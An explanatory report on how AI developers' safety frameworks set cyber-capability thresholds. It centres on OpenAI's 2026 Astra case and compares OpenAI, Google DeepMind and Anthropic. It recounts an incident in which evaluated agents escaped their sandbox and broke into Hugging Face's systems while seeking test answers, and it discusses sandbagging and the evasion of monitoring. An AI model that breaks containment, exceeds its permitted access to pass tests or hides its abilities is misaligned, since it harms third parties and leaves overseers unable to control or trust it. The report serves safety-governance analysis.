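# How early evidence of dangerous cyber capability restricts the development and release of AI models

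## Background: capability thresholds and the Astra case

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which capabilities would make its models dangerous and which protections it will apply to a model that has them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish one. OpenAI released its first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in 2023 and its second, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies differ a good deal in detail, but their shared elements include commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the protections are ready, and timetables for testing models during training and before and after release.

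These are mostly promises companies make to the public, though laws have begun to address some of the same issues. In 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet requirements in California and the European Union. The company still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where that approach exceeds legal requirements.

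Frameworks work through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must apply stronger protections. OpenAI sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Its concern in these areas is "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds. High means that a model would significantly increase existing dangers, and Critical means that it would create new dangers with no ready precedent. A High model needs security controls during development and safeguards against severe harm before deployment. A Critical model needs those safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

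### Why developers use capability as the trigger

A launch date is a commercial decision and doesn't indicate what a model can do, so it is a poor basis for scheduling a developer's only safety review. Abilities can also change quickly between launches. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, OpenAI reported its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weakened system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. After that jump, OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High. It deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by August it was considering whether another might be Critical.

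In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it had been confident in the safety of its earlier models because, even without safeguards, they were too weak to pose severe risks in areas like cybersecurity. Once a model is strong enough to pose those risks, safety depends on the safeguards. These take time to build and test, so the developer needs a warning well before launch. A capability threshold can provide one, and it lets the developer avoid unnecessary precautions for weaker models.

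Capability thresholds are harder to apply than release dates because a developer has to infer capabilities from tests, which can miss an ability or give unclear results. A strict threshold policy also slows a company down while its competitors carry on. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of models that outran its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026. It argued, in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. This is a serious objection to acting alone, but a weaker one to capability triggers in general, because a developer that accepts it still has to decide what security a dangerous model needs while work on it continues.

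### Training, evaluation, deployment and release

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The most relevant kind here is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks often require actions as well as text. A model may write and run code, open files or install software thousands of times on the developer's own computers.

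Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do or how it behaves. Developers evaluate models during and after training, and again before release. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, and external release makes it available to customers or the public. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups training and testing as "research", followed by internal and then external deployment. In this scheme, a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

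Internal deployment is easy to underrate. Much of the work inside an AI company now goes through agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions with software tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that, as of mid-August, agents in the company's research organization did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. OpenAI did not say how much of that work came from unreleased models, so the figure does not measure Astra's use, but it does show how much access to company systems agents can have without any product launch.

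### How an unreleased model can do harm

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability, for example to read private data or take control of a machine. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it. A model that can find zero-days and write exploits for them is valuable both to defenders, who can fix the flaws, and to attackers, who can exploit them.

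Theft is one way a model can cause harm before its release. An intruder who copies the weights can run the model on other computers, without the developer's account checks, monitoring and filters. Theft of an unfinished model may be especially harmful, because the developer may not yet have trained it to refuse harmful requests. Frameworks therefore include security controls for models still in development. When OpenAI raised its concern about Astra in August, the steps it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) included better protection and encryption of the weights.

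The other route is unauthorized action by the model itself. Developers guard against this with sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model's code can do and reach. But sandboxes are software and can have flaws, and a model that is good at finding flaws in other systems may well find them. In 2025, OpenAI warned that models able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could compromise its ability to track every other risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats misuse by malicious people and unauthorized action by the model as separate problems, and notes that unauthorized action is a risk during internal development as well as after release.

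Cybersecurity evaluations are meant to find the most a model can do, which testers can't measure if the model refuses a task or a filter blocks it. They may therefore switch off protections that customers would normally encounter. The model then works on attack problems with fewer restraints than it would have as a product, so containing it depends heavily on the sandbox.

### The Hugging Face incident

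In July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke out of their isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the main intrusion to an internal-only research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed as High. Astra was not involved. The agents were looking for answers to their test, a very hard set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that Hugging Face's own examination of the evidence also indicated that the agent had not been trying to break things. OpenAI's oversight failed too. It had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. One of its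 teams had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those observations were. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It quarantined the research model's weights and reported no effect on its customers' data.

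OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, so a policy that applied only at launch would never have covered it. The case is therefore a direct argument for protections during development. Most of the detailed account comes from OpenAI, although METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. Some of OpenAI's claims deserve caution. For example, it estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it had improved those monitors after learning of the incident. There is little dispute about the missed warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described using the company's own technical report.

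Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents that summer, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an article on the US congressman's website. A Meta model still in development got into another organization's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that allegation.

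### The sequence of the Astra case

Astra was OpenAI's next major model and was in development at the time. OpenAI released it a little over six weeks after the first restrictions.

- 20 July 2026: after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for models in training and then restored it with significant additional restrictions, as OpenAI later described.
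- 7 August: OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.
- 18 August: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out new standards for security, monitoring and alignment, and disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models intended for deployment.
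- 28 August: OpenAI restarted its largest RL run, which it had held back until new safety and security requirements were in place.
- 1 September: OpenAI concluded that Astra does meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to receive that designation.
- 3 September: OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, with a launch message that PC Gamer reproduced.

The July and August restrictions had different causes. The July restrictions followed a security breach, and OpenAI would have needed them even without Astra. The August restrictions on Astra followed test results and expert assessments of that model. OpenAI has not been clear about how far the causes overlap. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but two weeks later OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training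 after the incident to harden its training infrastructure. The incident probably prompted the training pause and the test results prompted the extra restrictions on Astra, so the Preparedness Framework does not explain all of that summer's slowdown.

The announcement of 7 August was a preliminary flag, meaning a finding that a model may have reached a threshold, made before the developer formally determines whether it has. Fortune missed this distinction on 18 August when it wrote that OpenAI had already determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. OpenAI itself wrote that day of "preliminary evidence" that the model "may meet" the threshold, and the formal determination came two weeks later. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release. Axios suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer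 had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk.

The formal determination came 25 days after the flag, and release began two days later. OpenAI therefore put most of Astra's extra protections in place while it could say only that it had not ruled out the danger. The company might have reached a firm finding sooner if it had devoted all its effort to getting one. But on these dates, a rule that required certainty would have begun to restrict Astra only two days before the launch.

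## How safety frameworks define a cyber trigger

OpenAI restricted Astra because of a doubt it could not resolve. A developer's framework determines whether it may or must do that while the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's has a formal test for danger and a few looser clauses that apply before a model meets it. Google DeepMind sets a warning level below the level it considers dangerous. Anthropic wrote a rule that treats a model as dangerous unless the company can show otherwise, but it used the rule for weapons such as pathogens and never set a matching threshold for cyberattacks.

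### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, was in force during the Astra case. OpenAI still linked to its announcement of that version on 1 September 2026, when it designated Astra as Critical. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* had already reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined in 2023. OpenAI did not mention a finished replacement in its two November posts on industry-wide limits.

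Press accounts have sometimes mixed up the versions of OpenAI's framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), for example, listed harmful persuasion among the risks the framework covers. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025, when it decided to track only risks that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm and a way to measure the capability. The harm must also be severe in scale, new (impossible to cause with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

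Cybersecurity met all five criteria. OpenAI counts a model as High in this area if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can qualify by automating attacks from start to finish against "reasonably hardened" targets, meaning systems whose owners have taken sensible steps to protect them. It can also qualify by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. The worry at this level is that attacks skilled people can already carry out would become cheap and frequent enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

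A model can also reach Critical in two ways. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems, given suitable tools but no human help. The second is to devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI fears that a single person or group with such a model could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Its September finding on Astra closely matched the first route. OpenAI wrote that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

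These definitions leave a lot to judgment. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many", how much time or computing power the model may use, or how "reasonably hardened" differs from "hardened". If a model broke into two of ten well-defended programs, the result would be alarming but wouldn't settle whether the model is Critical. Testers would have to try more systems, and each real, hardened system takes time to set up and check. The threshold's wording therefore tends to lengthen the period in which a developer has worrying evidence but hasn't determined whether the model meets the threshold.

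When OpenAI designates a model High in cybersecurity, the company must have safeguards against misalignment (behaviour the developers did not intend) before it uses the model on a large scale internally. This is the one requirement added to the usual security controls and pre-release safeguards, and a High designation in biology doesn't add it. The difference makes sense because a model that is good at breaking into computers directly threatens the company that runs it.

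OpenAI's main instruction for the Critical level is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework has pages of example safeguards for High but none for Critical. OpenAI explained that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

The halt is weaker than it first appears because it ends once OpenAI has specified the standards, which OpenAI itself writes. A separate rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI also judges whether they do. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the Critical standards before work resumes, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company followed the clause with Astra.

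### What changed from the 2023 version

OpenAI (2023) used four risk levels, from low to critical, and scored each model both before and after safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was high or below. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the levels to two thresholds, each tied to particular commitments. OpenAI also stopped judging safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now called flawed, and proposed to assess each safeguard separately.

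The 2025 wording made the Critical cyber threshold easier to reach. In 2023, the zero-day route required a model to find exploits "across all software projects", so a model that failed on even a few well-built programs would not have qualified. The 2025 version requires exploits in many hardened critical systems, which is still a very high bar, but a real model could plausibly meet it. Under the 2023 wording, Astra might have needed to qualify by the other route, which hardly changed.

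The 2023 version was stricter in another respect. OpenAI promised to run its evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever "effective compute" more than doubled. (Effective compute is the computing power that goes into a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.) The 2025 version has no such schedule. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it will test "an appropriate checkpoint", a saved copy of the model from partway through training. This is more flexible and avoids wasting effort on models that are clearly harmless, but it depends on somebody first seeing a reason to worry, which the old rule did not require.

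### Clauses that apply before a formal finding

OpenAI's ordinary process starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the internal body that reviews evidence about capabilities and safeguards. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or tests by an outside organization.

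OpenAI treats each round of test results as a lower bound on a model's ability, because someone may later get more out of the model with better tools or instructions. It also accounts for sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use. If testers can't overcome the sandbagging, they are supposed to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

OpenAI noted in its Frontier Governance Framework that failing some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but passing them doesn't show that a model has it. For example, a model that fails a test on known flaws in simplified systems is very unlikely to be able to break into a hardened power-grid controller. A model with a perfect score may or may not be able to, so the company can no longer use that test as evidence of safety. As models improve, they pass more of these tests, usually before anyone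 has built a test hard enough to prove the dangerous capability.

The milder of the framework's two clauses for this period commits OpenAI to start work on the matching safeguards if a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even without a formal determination. The clause sets no deadline for finishing them, and development can continue in the meantime.

The stronger clause covers models that have reached Critical or "are forecasted to reach" it. OpenAI says such models present severe dangers and requires additional safety and security controls during their development. Because a forecast is enough, the company could in principle apply the clause to a model that has no test results yet. However, OpenAI doesn't say how likely the model must be to reach Critical, how soon, or who makes the forecast.

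It is also unclear whether a forecast triggers the halt. The instruction to halt appears beside the definition of Critical, while the passage on forecasts mentions only extra controls. The most natural reading is that a forecast leads to tighter controls, and the halt applies only once a model is found to be Critical. OpenAI acted consistently with this reading in August, when it paused only part of its work on Astra.

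The best-known phrase of the Astra case, "cannot rule out", comes from neither clause. The Preparedness Framework has no rule that a model counts as over a threshold when the company can't show otherwise. The closest text is a sentence in the Frontier Governance Framework, where OpenAI reported that it had treated models this way "out of an abundance of caution", even without direct evidence. This practice is good, and OpenAI has followed it in several important cases, but the company could abandon it without amending its policy.

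OpenAI's leaders appoint the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which sends them recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decisions, including any decision to accept remaining risk. OpenAI says leadership can also decide without the SAG, so the group can't block a decision by delaying it. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. If a risk develops suddenly, the SAG can review it on a fast track.

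Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and find that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause reduces the competitive disadvantage of caution, but it also means that the protection a flagged model receives can depend on what a less careful rival has done.

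### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

OpenAI first acted on this kind of doubt in biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold there, it announced stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and additional security controls. When it flagged Astra 14 months later, OpenAI cited this precedent and said it was "applying the same principle".

ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a virtual computer to complete tasks, followed in July 2025. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the High safeguards. It did so even though, according to its safety report, the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is roughly what the High threshold describes.

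OpenAI first treated a model launch as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, so it applied the associated safeguards. Critics later disputed whether it had applied all of them.

The framework barely provides for this kind of precautionary classification. None of the outcomes it lists for the SAG has the group leave the question open and treat the model as dangerous in the meantime. The list isn't exhaustive, so OpenAI broke no rule by adding this one. The addition has also been useful, because the alternative in both cases was to release a model with weaker protections while experts argued about what it could do.

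Precaution was fairly easy in those two cases because a High classification mainly affects how a company releases and secures a model. OpenAI could add filters, monitoring and access rules, and still launch. That may well have been easier than spending weeks proving that the model fell short of the threshold. A Critical classification is much more disruptive because it restricts research and training. The earlier cases are therefore weak evidence of how a company behaves when precaution threatens its next model, and Astra was the first real test of that.

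### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has included early warning since it was first published in 2024. The third version, released in September 2025, uses critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the developer takes no measures to reduce it. The main CCL for cybersecurity is Cyber Uplift Level 1, which a model reaches when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

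Below each CCL, the company sets an alert threshold, a test result indicating that a model may reach the CCL before the next round of testing. The gap between the threshold and the CCL has to be wide enough to cover the progress models make between tests. In the 2024 version, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. If models improve faster than the company expected, the gap may be too small.

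A model is supposed to reach a Google DeepMind alert threshold before it becomes dangerous, which leaves some time to prepare. A model that passes one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds, however, may already be dangerous, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) then has to determine whether it is.

In 2025, Google said in the Gemini 2.5 technical report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 but had not reached the critical capability level (CCL) itself. It added that later models might reach the CCL in the foreseeable future. Google kept the model on sale but planned to test cyber capabilities more often and speed up its work on protections.

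Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold again in November 2025. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set of cyber tests but completed none of the 13 challenges from start to finish in a newer, harder set. Google concluded that the model was still below the CCL. Because of the earlier alert, Google did additional cyber testing when it assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026, and reached the same conclusion.

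In these three cases, the alerts changed how much Google tested and how quickly it prepared, but not who could use the models or where staff could run them. This follows the policy, under which the heavier requirements begin at the CCL. Once a model reaches a CCL, the company must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the release is acceptably safe, and an internal governance body must accept it before general release.

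The advantage of this system is that the company decides what will count as a warning before it sees the result, so nobody has to argue under commercial pressure about whether a doubt is serious enough. Its weakness is that the alert stops providing new information once one model after another scores above the alert threshold and below the CCL. The system then depends on the upper boundary, and on whether the company has tests hard enough to find it. This can become urgent quickly, as Gemini 3 Pro's results show. The older test set was nearly exhausted, and without the newer one Google would have had much less basis for saying that the model was below the CCL.

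### Anthropic's rule for unresolved cases

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of protections that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Under the version in force in May 2025, Anthropic could keep a new model at its existing level only if it could show that the model was sufficiently far below the next capability threshold. Otherwise, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI also tended to treat unresolved cases as dangerous, but out of habit rather than because of a written requirement.

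Anthropic used the rule on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The relevant threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with only basic technical training. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer say the model was clearly below it, as earlier models had been. It therefore introduced stronger security against theft of the model's weights and a narrow set of measures to stop people using the model for such weapons.

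Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional. It also said that adopting the protections early made releases simpler and let it improve the protections with experience. This supports the suspicion that precaution at this level is partly a matter of convenience, since the company avoided a long argument about one model and gained protections it would soon need for others.

Cyberattacks had no equivalent threshold. The policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate. Anthropic promised to test for it, consult experts and consider phased or tiered access for models with strong cyber capabilities, but no test result would automatically require a particular safeguard. A model good at hacking might still have benefited from ASL-3 security, which protects weights from theft whatever the thief's purpose, but the trigger for that protection would have been the model's weapons-related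 capabilities.

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ended the pause commitment in February 2026, gave more weight to regular published risk assessments but did not add a binding cyber trigger. In April, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because the model could find and exploit software flaws, and instead offered it to selected organizations for defensive work. Anthropic said in the model's system card that the policy had not required this decision.

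This was one of the most restrictive responses to cyber capability that any developer had made, and it came from the company with the least formal cyber rule. A developer can therefore be cautious without a framework trigger. But outsiders have nothing to check when the decision is left to the company's discretion. If Anthropic had released the model to everybody, nobody could have cited a threshold to show that it had broken a commitment.

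### The three approaches compared

The table shows how each company's published policy treats cyber capability. The Google DeepMind column follows the September 2025 version. The Anthropic column covers the 2025 rule for unresolved cases and the position since February 2026.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers action** | A model appears likely to cross High or Critical, is on course for Critical, or has crossed either threshold | A test result passes the alert threshold, or the model reaches the cyber CCL | No formal cyber threshold; company judgment |
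| **Standard of proof** | Likelihood or forecast for early steps; overall judgment for a finding; in practice, "cannot rule out" | A score fixed in advance for the alert; overall judgment for the CCL | For weapons in 2025, the company had to show that the model was safely below the threshold; none for cyber |
| **What follows** | Early work on safeguards; extra controls for forecast Critical models; a halt at Critical until standards exist | After an alert, more testing and faster preparation; at the CCL, a safety case before general release | For weapons in 2025, ASL-3 protections; for cyber, whatever limits the company chooses |
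| **Who decides** | The chief executive or a delegate, on the SAG's advice; the board can reverse | Internal governance bodies | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the policy |

Anthropic's 2025 rule handled doubt best, because it specified what the company should do when testing was inconclusive. Google DeepMind's alert gives the earliest warning but requires the least in response. OpenAI has the most detailed cyber thresholds and the strongest stated consequence, but the link between them is the weakest because it depends so heavily on how the company's leaders interpret a forecast. All three companies make the decision themselves.

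### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger that would apply to every developer. He argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should agree on common limits and commit not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached "a certain concrete milestone". The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

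Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To calculate log-perplexity, testers take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the logarithm, reverse its sign, and average over the whole text:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

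Here N is the number of tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of this score. Testers use text that they kept out of the model's training, because a model could otherwise score well on text it had memorized.

OpenAI published values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. One recent model scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and the recent model about 47%. Pachocki associates these seemingly small differences with large changes in ability. He wrote that transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged as scores fell below 0.8, and that the model at 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. He expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, but says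 he doesn't know what they will be.

He argues that later stages of training, such as RL, mostly draw out abilities that a model already gained in pretraining, the first major stage, when it learns to predict an enormous quantity of text. If that is right, developers could use perplexity to detect danger without having to guess which danger to test for. They could also measure it before RL and before they build any cyber tests for the new model. It might also stay useful longer than ordinary tests, which become useless once models get nearly everything right.

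Some AI laws use computing power to decide which models they cover. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi quoted a METR employee, speaking personally, who thought perplexity was a much better measure. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on the amount of computing power would miss.

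Perplexity has a serious gap as a cyber trigger, though. Pachocki conceded that it misses advances outside pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. thezvi pointed out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. Yet that period included the jump in capture-the-flag scores after which OpenAI began to plan for High cyber capability. A limit based on perplexity alone would probably have missed that jump. The measure did better with the GPT-5.3 generation, in which perplexity scores began to improve again and OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity.

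In *People must remain in control of the future*, a second OpenAI post that month, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman endorsed using perplexity "alongside other evaluations". They proposed limits, which can change over time, on how far AI surpasses people in intelligence, and said developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each successive threshold. For the first threshold, they want the conditions to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. They also complained that OpenAI's pause in September had hurt it competitively, and that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

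Most details of the proposal are still missing. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had not specified the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki's only example of a milestone was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he set no first limit and no date. The Greek outlet Infocom added that OpenAI had not said how the limits would be enforced or what part governments might play.

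Even honestly reported scores from two companies may not be comparable, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. PYMNTS reported that Microsoft's AI chief had objected that such scores may not be comparable, and Pachocki accepts that this is a challenge. If one company's tokens are longer, its model has to predict more text at a time, and its average score per token will look worse even if it predicts the whole text equally well. Scoring per character would remove that distortion but not the effect of training data, because a model trained on a lot of code will predict code well without necessarily being more intelligent in general.

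Verification is harder still, because third parties cannot check OpenAI's published values, as Infocom noted in relaying a TechCrunch report. OpenAI calculated the values on a snapshot of its own internal code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, which found no comparable figures from other companies. Pachocki chose this code because OpenAI relies on it most when judging its own progress. That is reasonable for an internal measure but makes the code a poor basis for a shared rule. thezvi also reported that OpenAI admitted the test text is small, and that the researcher Toby Ord was concerned the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement.

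OpenAI can't fix this by publishing the text, because developers could then train on it, on purpose or by accident, and raise their scores without changing their models much. An independent body could keep a test text secret and run it on each company's models, but it would need access to unreleased models, and OpenAI has not proposed such an arrangement. Without one, each developer would test its own model on its own data. A company whose model was close to the limit would have a strong commercial reason to choose a test that made the model appear to be within the limit.

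## How test results become a preliminary flag

Developers might one day use a shared perplexity limit as a common warning, but in August 2026 OpenAI had only its own cyber tests and expert opinion. It flagged Astra after a few days of testing and needed another 25 days to reach a formal finding. The flag was quicker because it required much less evidence. A few high scores can show that the old reasons for considering a model safe no longer hold. Showing that the model meets a definition as demanding as Critical takes longer because testers have to let it attack real, well-defended software.

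### From automated tests to a decision

OpenAI calls its automated tests "scalable evaluations" because staff can run them on every new model with little extra work. The tests measure proxies for dangerous cyber capability, such as the ability to exploit known flaws in a copy of a program. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds, using the model's strongest settings and the best tools available.

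The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how indicative thresholds work. On a test about problems in virology experiments, OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an 80th-percentile expert, and Astra scored 56%. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% against a threshold of 80%, but it had refused to answer many questions. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests in this group, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution.

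OpenAI has been less explicit about cybersecurity. Its safety report on GPT-5.6 presented three public cyber benchmarks as background information, with no High or Critical threshold. OpenAI later used versions of the same benchmarks as evidence that Astra was Critical, again without stating what score would have indicated this. Readers can see that Astra outperformed its predecessor, but they can't compare its scores with a threshold set in advance.

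The Capabilities Report that goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) also covers anything that affects how to read the scores, such as signs that a model had already seen the answers. The framework provides for an immediate all-clear only if the model stayed below the indicative thresholds. Otherwise, the SAG will normally either find that the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a deep dive. The SAG has no formula for combining the evidence. It can give a high score little weight if the test was poor, and a single success against a real target may count for more than a set of benchmark results.

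A preliminary flag comes after the automated results have ruled out an easy all-clear and before the deep dive is finished. Astra seems to fit this pattern, but OpenAI mentioned neither the SAG nor a Capabilities Report in its announcement of 7 August, so outsiders don't know whether the SAG had formally reviewed the evidence. OpenAI wrote that internal tests "over the past few days" and expert assessments had led it to its conclusion the night before. To its credit, it told the public within a day.

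### Why one test gives only a lower bound

When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found a way to get the model to show it. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

The time limit alone can change a test's result. In one assessment of Astra, the model needed 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a browser, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. When OpenAI ran the ExploitGym benchmark on GPT-5.6 Sol, it limited each attempt to two or six hours. OpenAI dropped the time limit for Astra and capped only the amount of text the model could produce.

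Scores for the same model can also change between reports. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, has a benchmark called FrontierCyber that uses real software and hardware. In the results published with its release, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%. In the later Astra report, it solved 34 of 226, or about 15%. OpenAI didn't explain the difference, and the sets of challenges weren't identical, so the increase isn't clean evidence that better methods improved the model's performance. Still, treating the first score as the model's limit would have underestimated its later result.

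People can also get more out of a model than it achieves alone. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work, to find two unknown flaws in Chrome that together could defeat the browser's sandbox. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as below Critical, which is compatible with this result because a Critical model must work without human help. But the two findings suggest that what was missing was partly expert judgment, which the next model might have.

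One verified break-in shows that a model can break into that system under those conditions. A developer needs many failed attempts, in varied conditions, before it can reasonably call a model safe, because a single failure shows very little.

### What the public learned about Astra, and when

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores jumped in late 2025, and that the company published them with a warning that upcoming models might reach the High level. By the time OpenAI assessed Astra, its internal capture-the-flag test was too easy to distinguish between strong models, so the company retired it.

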